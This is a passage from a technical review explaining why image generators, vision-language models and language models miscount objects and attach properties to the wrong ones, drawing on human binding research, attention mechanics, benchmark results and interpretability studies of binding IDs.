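# Why neural generators miscount objects and give properties to the wrong ones

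## The errors, the binding problem and the three kinds of model

Neural networks that draw pictures, describe pictures or answer questions about a text make similar errors with objects. They miscount them, merge two into one, or give one object a property that belongs to another. For example, an image generator, a model that produces a picture from a text prompt, may draw a blue apple when asked for a red apple and a blue cup, or nine candles when asked for seven.

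Those two cases are invented. A real one comes from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a test in which researchers showed a VLM a Raven matrix, the grid of abstract patterns used in intelligence tests, and asked it to describe one block. It answered "a triangle with an X inside", which combined elements of that block and the one next to it. Such errors became significantly rarer when the researchers cut the grid into separate images, so much of the trouble came from having several figures in one picture.

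### Counting, individuation and binding

Counting means giving the number of objects that fit a description, either by reporting it or by drawing that many. It requires individuation, which means keeping objects separate, even identical ones, so that each is counted once. Binding means representing which features belong to the same object, not just which features are present. A binding error assigns a feature that is present in the scene to the wrong object, as when a model reports a blue square in a scene that contains a red square and a blue circle. The blue apple is also a binding error. In generated images, this kind of colour error is called colour leakage, a term that also covers colour that spills onto the background.

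The psychologist Anne Treisman (1996), in *The Binding Problem*, put binding and individuation into a single requirement: some mechanism has to tie together the information about each object and distinguish it from the information about the others. But a model can still miscount objects when it can't mix up their colours. If all seven candles are white, swapping the colours of two changes nothing, yet a model can still draw nine. Only position distinguishes one candle from the next. Huang and colleagues build this into their definitions. No two objects may have exactly the same features, and location usually separates otherwise identical objects. On that view, keeping identical objects apart amounts to binding each of them to a position.

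### What a sum of features loses

Neural networks store information as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Imagine a network with one vector each for red, blue, square and circle, which stores a scene by adding up the vectors of everything in it. A red square beside a blue circle gives

red + square + blue + circle.

Swapping the colours gives a blue square and a red circle, and the sum is blue + square + red + circle, the same total. Any later part of the network that receives only this total gets identical input for both scenes, so it must give the same answer when asked for the colour of the square. Training it for longer cannot help, because the addition has destroyed the information about which colour belongs to which shape. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the same loss with a red apple and a green pear.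 They call it by an older name, the "superposition catastrophe", and trace a simple form of the problem to Frank Rosenblatt's work of 1961.

The sum also loses information needed for counting. Take three red squares, two red circles and two blue squares. Their sum contains red five times, blue twice, square five times and circle twice. Five red squares and two blue circles give the same sum, and so do four red squares with one each of the other three combinations. The sum shows that there are seven objects and that five are red, but the number of red squares could be three, four or five. A binding failure can therefore cause a wrong count when a question names two features.

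A network may hold even less information than the sum. Huang and colleagues define a feature code, a list of ones and zeros that records only whether each feature occurs somewhere in the scene, and an object code, which has an entry for every possible object. The feature code can be worked out from the object code, but not the other way round. With two colours and two shapes, a feature code that marks all four features as present fits seven different sets of objects: two sets of two, four sets of three, and the set of all four. They define binding as specifying the object code.

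One solution is a conjunctive code, which gives each combination its own vector, so that "red square" and "red circle" have no part in common. The scheme that uses the same vector for red in every red object is a compositional code. The two scenes above always have different representations in a conjunctive code, but it needs many more vectors. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 vectors in a compositional code and 100 in a conjunctive one. Adding ten sizes raises the totals to 30 and 1,000.

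Storage is the smaller problem with a conjunctive code. Nothing the network learns about red squares carries over to red circles, and a combination that never occurred in training has no vector. Greff and colleagues add that object-specific features lack a common format, which makes objects hard to compare. The code also does not settle individuation, because two identical red squares share the same vector and something else has to mark that there are two.

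So there is a trade-off between reuse and confusion, which Frankland, Webb and colleagues describe in information-theoretic terms in *No Coincidence, George*. Using similar codes for similar things helps an agent cope with new situations, but it also makes items harder to tell apart when the agent has to hold several at once, and the confusion grows with the number of items. *No Coincidence, George* offers this as the reason people, despite their vast long-term memory, begin to fail at remembering coloured squares in a display once it contains more than four or five.

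### The evidence from human vision

Psychologists studied the problem long before image generators existed. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that people register simple features such as colour and orientation early, and in parallel across the whole visual field. According to the theory, people join these features into objects only by directing attention, the "glue", to one place at a time.

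To test this, six people searched cards that held 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. In one condition the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so only its combination of colour and shape distinguished it. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that implied about 60 milliseconds per letter. The line was a little less than half as steep when the target was present as when it was absent, roughly as expected if people check items one at a time and stop when they find the target. In the other condition the target was either a blue letter or an S, so a single feature was enough to find it. There each extra letter added about 3 milliseconds when the target was present.

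If attention joins features, overloading it should make people pair them wrongly. Treisman and Gelade called these wrong pairings "illusory conjunctions"; a person might, for example, see a green rose in a red vase. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) tried to produce such errors in the laboratory in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. Treisman later described the experiment in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*. People saw a display for about a fifth of a second and had to report two digits first, then any coloured letters they had noticed. On about one trial in three they paired a colour with the wrong letter, nearly as often as they paired them correctly. Similarity between the objects made no difference. People were as likely to fill a large triangle with the blue of a small outlined circle as with the blue of another large triangle.

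Researchers disagree about what these errors mean. *Demystifying visual awareness* attributes them to the difficulty of the whole task, which the experimenters set by adjusting the display time. It points out that people make no errors when the task is easier and merely guess when it is harder. A later experiment, *The eye that binds*, found evidence against guessing. Most participants made illusory conjunctions more often than comparable errors of other kinds, and they made more of them on the letter that they usually reported first and with more confidence. This supports the view that the errors are real, but leaves open whether the missing resource is attention in Treisman's sense.

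Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, reject the premise of the binding problem. Recordings show that visual neurons respond to several features at once, so the brain may never separate an object's features and then have to reassemble them, and the problem "may be an artifact of theoretical assumptions". They also cite artificial networks, which process images successfully without a separate binding step. The triangle with an X inside weakens that last argument, since a network can be good at recognising objects and still mix up the features of several. But their emphasis on features that naturally occur together matters for designing tests. Treisman and Gelade had already noted that nobody is likely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky, because expectation fills in what attention misses. A generator may likewise draw a red apple beside a yellow banana correctly because it has learned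 which colours those fruits usually have, so arbitrary pairings are a harder and more informative test.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, applied the psychology to AI. They found that VLMs and image generators of that year counted reliably only up to about five objects, close to what people manage at a glance. They also concluded from the binding errors that the models use compositional codes, since a model with a conjunctive code, which has a separate vector for every combination of properties, would have nothing to confuse. The models probably developed compositional codes because vast and varied training data forced them to generalise. Extra training on crowded scenes might therefore cure the errors by pushing a model towards conjunctive codes, but this could make it generalise less well. The researchers preferred serial processing,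 in which a model handles objects one after another.

Errors are only indirect evidence of a model's code, but Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, checked the inference inside a model. They showed the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B single coloured shapes and measured how similar its internal vectors were for each pair of objects. If two objects share one feature, a compositional code predicts intermediate similarity and a conjunctive code predicts none. The measured pattern correlated at 0.93 with the compositional prediction and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. Some correlation with both is expected, because both predict that an object resembles itself.

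### How the three kinds of model work

The toy network, with its single sum, is too simple to represent a modern model. Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, which keep a long sequence of vectors and so have room to store objects separately. Their errors depend on how they turn those vectors into output.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 34 of them in Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B. In every layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector on its own. After the last layer, a step called the readout uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. If the text mentions Ann's red hat and Bob's blue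 one, and the question is about Bob's, attention has to move information about the colour from its place in the text to that last vector. Language models track which attribute belongs to which entity partly by adding a matching vector, called a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute.

Attention does the carrying. From each token's vector $x_i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying $x_i$ with a matrix that the model learned in training. The output for token $i$ is then

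$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The query works like a search term and the keys like labels. The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ measures how well they match, the exponentials turn the matches into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. In a language model a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. Each layer runs many such lookups side by side, and each of them is an attention head.

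The formula does not require an exact match. Suppose the query is red + square, and the scene contains a red square, a red circle and a blue circle whose keys are the sums of their features. If the feature vectors have length one and are perpendicular, the matches are 2, 1 and 0. Without the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$, the weights are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. About a quarter of what the lookup returns comes from the red circle, which is how objects that share a feature interfere with each other. Larger matches would sharpen the weights, so training can reduce this blending. Although both are called attention, Treisman's attention visits one place after another, whereas a transformer layer weighs all tokens in a single step. A model comes closest to the human procedure when it writes out several tokens and deals with a different object at each.

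A VLM feeds the output of a vision encoder into a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small squares and produces one vector, called a patch token, for each. Some encoders also produce a summary token, which is one vector for the whole image. In Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 tokens. Each token then covers a square 56 pixels wide. Two small objects inside that square end up in one average, which is close to the toy sum, although the encoder's vectors also carry information about position and surroundings.

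Other models compress the patch features with a learned network instead of averaging them. Qwen3-VL merges each block of 2 × 2 patch features into a single token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In the basic design, nothing after the merger is specific to vision. The patch vectors enter the language model's context like the vectors of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL. The model then produces text with the same readout as before.

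An image generator turns text into a picture. Most of the generators whose internals researchers have studied are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until an image remains. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example. Its text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, is Qwen3-VL with its weights frozen, so a generator can inherit whatever a VLM represents badly. A transformer then removes noise from a compressed grid of vectors, 16 times smaller than the image in each direction, so a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels corresponds to a 64 × 64 grid. Finally, a decoder turns the clean grid into pixels.

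The prompt influences the picture through attention. According to *E-MMDiT* (2025), early diffusion models used cross-attention, in which image positions supply the queries and the prompt's words supply the keys and values. Newer models use joint attention over text and image tokens together, so the words also take in information from the emerging picture. In *SeFi-Image* (2026), the two kinds of token first pass through blocks with separate weights, linked by joint attention, and later through blocks that treat them as one sequence. Under either arrangement, an image position where the apple will appear has to draw on "red" and not on "blue", and colour leakage results when it does not.

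### What probes and causal interventions can show

Researchers look for these errors inside a model with two main tools. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read a property from the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. They collect activations for many scenes whose content they know, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. For binding, Huang and colleagues train probes to predict which objects are present, and further probes to predict which features are, and then subtract:

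$$I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z)$$

Here $Z$ is the model's representation, $O$ is the object code, $F$ is the feature code, and $I$ is the information, in bits, that one variable holds about another. The difference measures how much the representation contains about objects beyond a list of features. In the example with two colours and two shapes, if all seven possible scenes are equally likely, a representation that identifies the scene scores $\log_2 7$, about 2.8 bits, and one that holds only the four features scores zero.

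A probe can make a representation look either poorer or more useful to the model than it is. The probe's prediction error sets only an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty about the objects, so a weak probe understates how much information the representation holds. Huang and colleagues compare several families of probe for this reason. A probe's success is easier to misinterpret than its failure, because it shows that the information is available but not that the model uses it. Researchers fit the probe's weights to the correct answers, while the model's later layers have different weights from different training. A probe may therefore recover "seven" from activations that the later layers never use in that way, and the model may still answer "nine".

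For that, researchers make a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and observe how the output changes. Haputhanthri and colleagues did this with Molmo-7B, a VLM that counts by writing down the coordinates of each object before it gives the total. They picked two objects, A and B, from one such list. When the model was about to write the coordinates of A, they replaced its attention map, the set of weights over the image, with the map for B. The model became more likely to write the coordinates of B. The effect peaked sharply in layer 19, the same layer in which the centre of attention lay closest to the coordinates that the model wrote. The swap showed that attention in that layer steers the answer, whereas the match alone would have been only a correlation, much like a successful probe.

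Interventions also have limits. A transplanted activation can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, and an effect in one layer does not rule out a second route to the same answer. A null result is weak evidence because another part of the network may compensate for the change.

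## How often models miscount and mix up properties

Image generators now usually put the right colour on the right object, but they still miscount. SDXL, a leading open generator of 2023, got about one image in five right when a prompt asked for two objects and specified a colour for each. FLUX.2-dev, an open model from late 2025, gets about 95 per cent of requested attributes right but only about two thirds of requested counts. The best VLMs correctly count up to 20 objects in an ordinary photograph more than nine times in ten. In crowded scenes, they correctly identify a property of one particular object only about half the time.

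Most of these figures come from automatic judges. These judges are usually neural networks that detect objects or answer questions about images, so they make some of the same errors as the models they evaluate.

### Small requests and the GenEval detector

The standard test for image generators has been GenEval, which Dhruba Ghosh, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ludwig Schmidt introduced in 2023. Its 553 short prompts fall into six groups: one object, two objects, up to four objects of one kind, one object in a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects with a colour each. The last group, colour attribution, tests colour binding.

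The generator makes four images per prompt. Mask2Former, a network that detects 80 kinds of everyday object, looks for and counts the requested objects in each image. CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture fits a phrase, identifies their colours. An image passes only if it meets the whole prompt, and the overall score is the average of the six pass rates.

Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity and Beyond*, ran GenEval on six open models released between 2023 and 2025. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, ran it on FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a compact model from 2026. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

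| Model | Released | Counting | One object, one colour | Two objects, a colour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 2023 | 40.9 | 86.2 | 21.0 |
| PixArt-α | 2023 | 43.8 | 80.1 | 9.3 |
| Flux-Dev | 2024 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 47.0 |
| Infinity-8B | 2025 | 77.8 | 88.6 | 76.5 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 2026 | 80.0 | 91.0 | 71.0 |

A two-colour prompt can fail because an object is missing or has a colour not in the prompt, so the last column overstates binding errors. A rough calculation can separate these causes. SDXL drew both objects on 66 per cent of the two-object prompts and coloured a single object correctly 86 per cent of the time. If those errors were independent, about 49 per cent of its two-colour images should pass (0.66 × 0.86 × 0.86), but only 21 per cent did, a shortfall that binding errors would produce. The calculation predicts 74 per cent for Infinity-8B, which scored slightly higher,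 and 80 per cent for FLUX.2-Klein-9B, which scored 71. Most of this shortfall has therefore disappeared since 2023. But the calculation assumes that the detector's results are correct, and many of them are wrong.

Mun and colleagues checked those verdicts using images from their system, EPIC, which compares each generated image with the prompt and edits or redraws it if a requirement fails. They gave GPT-5.5, a much newer model, the 227 final images that GenEval's detector had rejected. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them, including 75 of the 90 rejected for colour attribution and 35 of the 41 rejected for counting. In one case the detector had rejected a picture of an orange donut and a yellow stop sign because it found no stop sign. In another it had read a red apple as pink. Arbitrary colours make a good binding test, but a detector trained on ordinary photographs can misread them.

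If GPT-5.5 is right, EPIC's failure rate drops from 22.5 per cent to under 4 per cent for colour attribution, and from 12.8 per cent to about 2 per cent for counting. For colour attribution, GPT-5.5 rejected only 15 of the 90 images that the detector had rejected. All these images had already gone through EPIC's checks, so a generator working alone would do worse. Mun and colleagues re-examined only the images that the detector had failed, so any wrong images that it passed would raise the rates.

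GenEval can therefore no longer separate strong generators. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports scores of 0.61 when GenEval appeared and about 0.90 for recent models, and much of the remaining 0.10 may be detector error. A training experiment suggests that GenEval scores are also easier to raise than scores on its successor, GenEval 2. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained the open generator Qwen-Image-2512 on critiques of its own pictures, which raised its GenEval score from 0.747 to 0.882. When they used the same method on GenEval 2, the score rose only from 32.6 to 35.5 out of 100.

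### Several requirements in one prompt

Amita Kamath and colleagues published GenEval 2 in 2025. It has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 requirements. One of the longest is "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin", which specifies three objects, three attributes, two counts and two positions.

A VLM answers a question about each requirement, and the requirement's score is the probability the VLM assigns to the correct answer. The prompt's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a single failure lowers it sharply. If four requirements score 0.9 and one scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the geometric mean is 0.37.

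The table gives Mun and colleagues' GenEval 2 results as scores out of 100. The first two columns are for single requirements and the last two are for whole prompts.

| Generator | Attributes | Counts | Prompts with 3 requirements | Prompts with 10 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-Klein-4B | 81.7 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 8.8 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 88.9 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 17.2 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 95.1 | 65.5 | 73.2 | 17.7 |
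| FLUX.2-Klein-9B with EPIC | 92.2 | 85.0 | 89.2 | 48.4 |

All three generators are much worse at counts than at attributes. Colours were already improving faster than counts on T2I-CompBench++, an older benchmark with graded scores. Shahabadi and colleagues found that its colour score rose from 0.593 for SDXL to 0.827 for Infinity-8B, while its counting score rose only from 0.504 to 0.612.

Whole-prompt scores fall steeply as prompts add requirements, partly because each requirement is another chance to fail. EPIC checks images by counting objects with a separate detector, then adds, removes or redraws objects to correct them. This raised the same generator's count score from 57.6 to 85.0. It took an average of 13.6 calls to the generator or editor per prompt, and EPIC still scored under 50 on the longest prompts.

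*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested six generators from Google, ByteDance and OpenAI, all from 2025 or earlier, on about 5,000 prompts assembled from templates and 250 written by people. The human-written prompts include metaphors, dense scenes and unusual compositions. A detector that accepts any object name finds the objects, and a VLM names each object's colour from a cropped image. Seedream 3.0 had the best colour score on both sets, with 0.63 on the template prompts and 0.57 on the human-written ones. GPT Image 1's scores were 0.59 and 0.31.

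SANEval's counting scores are harder to interpret because an object that appears in the wrong number still earns half credit. The right number earns full credit, and a missing object earns nothing. The best score on the template prompts was 0.61, shared by Imagen 4.0 Ultra and Nano Banana. That score could mean that anywhere from 22 per cent of the counts were exact, if no objects were missing, to 61 per cent, if every error was a missing object. On the prompts that people wrote, the best counting score was 0.43.

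Pramanik and colleagues also had four people rate how well 500 images matched their prompts, then correlated the ratings with the automatic scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. SANEval's scores correlated at 0.22 when the researchers rounded the average ratings and 0.10 when they did not. The scores from two older benchmarks, GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, had almost no correlation with the ratings, at −0.03 and −0.02.

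### Larger numbers

GenEval stops at four objects. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) extends the range to 100, with 640,000 prompts covering 1,600 kinds of object. Three detectors estimate the number of objects in each image, and the score is one minus the relative error. An image with 30 objects where the prompt asked for 40 would therefore score 0.75 if the detectors' estimate were correct. The score measures how close a generator comes to the requested number, but gives little information about how often it is exact.

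FLUX.2-dev scored 0.56 for requests of 1 to 25 objects, 0.37 for 26 to 50, and 0.08 for 76 to 100. When prompts asked for two kinds of object, each with its own number, it scored 0.45, 0.28 and 0.04 in the same ranges. CountGen, a method designed for counting, scored 0.69 for 1 to 25 objects of a single kind but only 0.13 for 76 to 100. Among five commercial systems, the best score for 1 to 25 objects was below 0.75, and none scored above 0.16 for more than 75.

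Several features of the test lower these scores. Half the prompts add words such as "blurry", "overlapping", "merged" or "cropped", which describe pictures that are hard to count. The score also adds up the detectors' confidence in each object, so ten perfectly drawn objects, each detected with 80 per cent confidence, count as eight. SDXL scored 0.55 on the lowest range, almost the same as FLUX.2-dev, although FLUX.2 models do far better than SDXL on GenEval's small counts. Either models have barely improved at larger numbers or the score is too coarse to show the improvement.

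The decline up to 50 objects is better supported than the scores beyond it. Up to 50, the detectors' counts correlated above 0.8 with those of human annotators. Between 76 and 100, the correlation was about 0.4, and the annotators often disagreed with one another. The commercial results are a poor guide to current systems, because the researchers collected them between January 2025 and July 2026 and OpenAI's images came from DALL-E 3.

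GenOlympiad tests newer generators on 801 prompts in nine areas, which Hu and colleagues selected for their difficulty. One area, quantity and precision, covers large numbers of objects, exact ratios, angles and instrument readings, so it measures more than counting. Under the strict score, an image earns credit only if it meets every hard requirement. In this area, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 17.1 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 13.2 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 10.4. Google's earlier Nano Banana scored 1.3 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-Image-1 scored 2.7. FLUX.2-dev scored 1.4.

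Hu and colleagues got a far better score, 40.8, by having a language model, GPT-6 Astra, write the code for a web page that renders the scene. A program can place exactly 35 objects by repeating an instruction 35 times. The pictures were less attractive, with an aesthetic score of 4.61 out of 10 against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts also helped, raising GPT-Image-2.5's score in this area from 13.2 to 24.3. Since the generator stayed the same, some of the errors must come from working out what to draw.

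GenOlympiad uses a more careful judge than most benchmarks. When a VLM answered 117 difficult questions directly, it agreed with people 68.4 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5 per cent when the VLM first marked the evidence on the image, for example with a box around each object, and a fixed script then did the counting. If the marking fails repeatedly, the benchmark leaves the task out of the score. This happens when objects overlap too much to separate, which is one result of poor individuation. Weaker generators had more tasks left out, so their scores may be too high.

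### Human counts and automatic counts

The clearest human-checked figures for small numbers come from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who inspected 6,240 images in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*. The prompts asked for two to four phones, chairs or traffic lights, or for an object with three to six parts, such as the leaflets of a clover or the drawers of a dresser. An image passed if its objects were clearly countable and their number was right.

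On a sample of 1,140 images per generator, Qwen-Image-2512 passed 92.0 per cent of the time, Z-Image 71.3 and FLUX.2-dev 66.6. Many of FLUX.2-dev's failures were images of traffic lights, only 15.6 per cent of which were countable. In many of the others, it put several sets of lights on one pole, which left the number of traffic lights unclear. Two annotators agreed on whether an image passed for 94.6 per cent of images in a broad sample and 86.4 per cent of the traffic-light images. They disagreed more about what should count as one object than about how many there were, and gave the same number for 98.4 per cent of the images both considered countable.

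Li and colleagues then graded the same images with 20 combinations of VLM and instructions. People had put Qwen-Image-2512 25.4 points ahead of FLUX.2-dev, and every combination reduced that lead, one of them to 0.4 points. The researchers graded Z-Image with a single VLM under four sets of instructions, and the VLM ranked it below FLUX.2-dev each time, although people had ranked it above. This reversal depends on the particular prompts, and people might rank the two generators differently on others.

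The VLM judges erred in both directions. Some overrated FLUX.2-dev's traffic lights by more than 70 points because they accepted images that people had rejected as uncountable. Others underrated Qwen-Image-2512's clovers by up to 40 points because they miscounted leaflets. Such errors can cancel out. One judge's overall pass rate was within 3 points of the human rate, even though it agreed only weakly with people about which images passed. Stronger VLMs also miscounted. On clover images that people considered countable, GPT-5.5 gave the right number 59.9 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 57.0 per cent of the time. A difference of a few points between two generators on an automatic counting benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one counts better.

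The result also suggests that GPT-5.5 may have accepted some incorrect images on GenEval, although pictures of three apples or four microwaves are easier to judge than pictures of clover leaves.

### Vision-language models

Researchers can test VLMs without an automatic judge because people can work out the right answers in advance. Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues did this in *Vision language models are blind* (2024), using simple tasks such as counting overlapping circles or the points where two lines cross. The leading VLMs of that year answered less than 60 per cent of the questions correctly on average.

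Scores on those tasks are not directly comparable with the current figures in *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026), but the newer figures show how much ordinary counting has improved. HoloCount has 2,480 questions in 20 groups, and only the exact number counts as correct. On photographs with up to 20 objects of the requested kind, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 92.9 per cent. It scored 90.1 per cent when the question specified a colour, which made the count depend on binding.

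Accuracy fell more in earlier models when a counting question included a colour. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 80.8 per cent on plain counting and 72.3 per cent on counting with a colour, a gap of 8.5 points. In the newer model the gap is 2.8 points. The two groups of questions use different images, so the gap is only a rough measure of binding.

Qwen3-VL-32B answered 84.1 per cent of HoloCount's plain counting questions correctly. It was the judge when Mun and colleagues repeated their test with five random seeds, so some of the counting errors that GenEval 2 reports may be the judge's mistakes.

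Dense scenes are much harder. Deng and colleagues tested these by scattering many symbols over a blank canvas. Most open models gave the exact number less than 10 per cent of the time, and Gemini-2.5-Pro never did. The later Gemini-3.1-Pro gave the exact number for 49 per cent of the images and came within 5 per cent of it for 79 per cent.

Progress has been uneven. When asked about objects that were absent from the image, Gemini-3.1-Pro correctly answered zero only 55.2 per cent of the time, the lowest score of any model tested, while the small Qwen3-VL-8B scored 96.4 per cent. Extended reasoning improved counting overall, raising the average score of Qwen3.5 models by 10.6 to 15.4 points. This fits the idea that handling objects one after another reduces errors, although longer reasoning can also help a model interpret the question.

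Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, tested models on crowded scenes with both kinds of question. On average, a target object had 47.7 others of the same category around it. In the binding test, a model had to find one object from a description, such as a plant in a vertically striped pot, and choose the right value for one of its properties. On real photographs, people scored 89.3 per cent and the best model, GPT-5, scored 52.8 per cent. Always picking the most common answer for each type of question scored 34.3 per cent.

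Binding errors explain only part of that gap, because the model also has to understand a long description and find the object it refers to. Marking the target on the image raised accuracy by about 15.5 points on average. Cropping the image around the target, which enlarged the target and removed many of its neighbours, raised the average of 13 open models from 39.5 to about 48 per cent. The same models averaged 76.2 per cent on ordinary benchmarks.

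Error rates also depended on the property. Models failed 26 per cent of questions about a pillow's type, but 78 per cent of those about its colour. They could produce this pattern by looking at the wrong pillow, if neighbouring pillows were of the same type but different colours, or by misreading the colour of the correct one.

For counting, Mundra and colleagues used a score that gives credit for near misses. The best model on real photographs, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored 56.7, compared with 87.7 for people. Averaged over all the models, 35 per cent of answers were exact when the true number was three, 29 per cent when it was five, 3 per cent when it was seven and none when it was 14.

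The models also went from overcounting to undercounting as the number of matching objects grew. When no object matched the description, they reported about one on average, so they were counting similar objects that did not match. When seven matched, they fell short by 2.3 on average, and when 14 matched, by 9.6. The descriptions make these questions harder than a plain count, which helps explain why the results are so much worse than HoloCount's for numbers under 20.

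### Which errors remain common

Image generators now rarely leave out an ordinary object. FLUX.2-dev scored 96 per cent in GenEval 2 for including the requested objects. Wrong colours have also become uncommon when a prompt names two or three clearly different things, at least in the open models that researchers have tested most closely. The newest commercial generators are harder to assess on colour because GenOlympiad has no separate score for colour binding.

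Counting errors depend more on the model and the number requested. For two to six objects or parts, the human checks found failure rates between 8 and 33 per cent. Even the best generators still get exact numbers in the dozens wrong in most images, and errors become more common when each group of objects has its own number, colour and position.

VLMs make the most errors in scenes where objects are small, partly hidden or surrounded by similar objects. A large Qwen3.5 model got 90.7 per cent of HoloCount's plain counts right, but only 64.1 per cent when objects were heavily occluded, 58.4 per cent when they were tiny and 9.0 per cent in dense scenes. VLMs are worst at binding properties to objects when a question asks about one object among many of its kind. Campbell and colleagues similarly found that VLMs search less accurately when distractors share features with the target. Neither HoloCount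 nor the crowded-scene study tested the GPT-6 models, so the strongest current systems may have lower error rates.

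## How language models keep track of which property belongs to which entity

Binding is easiest to study in text. A researcher can change one word of a passage, knows which token carries each name and each property, and can check the answer without an automatic judge. In a typical test, the model is given a passage in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and must name the city where Bob lives. Because the link between Bob and Thailand exists only in that passage, the model cannot have learned it in training and has to represent it in its activations as it processes the text.

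### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, introduced the idea of binding IDs, the matching vectors that mark a pair. On their account, the activation at the token for an attribute $a$ in the $k$-th pair is a sum:

$$Z = f(a) + b(k)$$

Here $f(a)$ stands for the attribute, such as France, and $b(k)$ marks the pair it belongs to. Entities are represented the same way, with their own vectors. Pairs are numbered from zero, so Alice and France carry marker 0, and Bob and Thailand carry marker 1. When asked about Bob, the model looks for the attribute whose marker matches his.

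The scheme works only because every token keeps its own vector. Markers could not help the toy network that stores a scene as one sum, because the sum would contain the same markers no matter which colour belonged to which shape.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the account in LLaMA-30B, a language model Meta released in 2023. If the account is right, everything the model later uses about an attribute should be stored in that attribute's own activations, a property they call factorizability. They ran the model on a second passage with other people and countries, copied the activations of its first country into the original passage and kept all other activations fixed. For example, if the first country in the second passage was Greece, the model should now place Alice in Athens and leave Bob in Bangkok. The answers changed as predicted, and replacing the names' activations worked the same way.

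The account also predicts position independence, meaning that the model finds a pair by its marker, not by its place in the text. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by altering the position information that transformers keep for each token, so that the two names gradually moved past each other. If position determined the binding, the model would have swapped Alice's and Bob's countries, but its answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small, gradual effect, which the researchers attributed to a general preference for whichever country came later.

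Their most direct test swapped only the markers. Nobody can observe $b(0)$ or $b(1)$ directly, because each is always mixed with some country. But subtracting the average for first-placed countries from the average for second-placed ones, over many passages, cancels the countries and leaves the difference $b(1) - b(0)$. Adding this difference to France and subtracting it from Thailand should give France Bob's marker and Thailand Alice's.

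Without any change, the model answered 99 per cent of questions about the first person correctly. Swapping the markers on only the countries reduced its accuracy to 0, and so did swapping them on only the names. When the researchers swapped both, the markers matched again and accuracy returned to 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference, so the effect depended on the vectors' direction.

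Markers taken from one kind of sentence also work in others. In passages with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the markers, which reduced accuracy to about one in three, and then added markers from the same task or from different ones. Markers from the same task restored accuracy to 88 per cent, and those from questions about coloured shapes restored it to 71 per cent. Markers from short biographies raised it only to 47 per cent. The interventions worked better in larger models. On one question-answering task the researchers found a different mechanism, which they call direct binding, so binding IDs are common but not universal.

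In LLaMA-13B, the researchers fixed the marker of one pair and tried many different vectors as the other pair's marker. When the two markers were close together, accuracy was near 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two answers. When they were far apart, accuracy was high, even for vectors the model had not produced itself. So markers are points in a continuous space, and a model can confuse two that are too close together.

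### Order of mention and lookbacks

One direction in a language model's activation space corresponds to the order in which things appear. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama 2 7B passages about seven objects in seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and looked for the directions along which the activations for the boxes varied most. In the middle layers, one direction tracked whether a box came first, second, third and so on. They call this the ordering ID.

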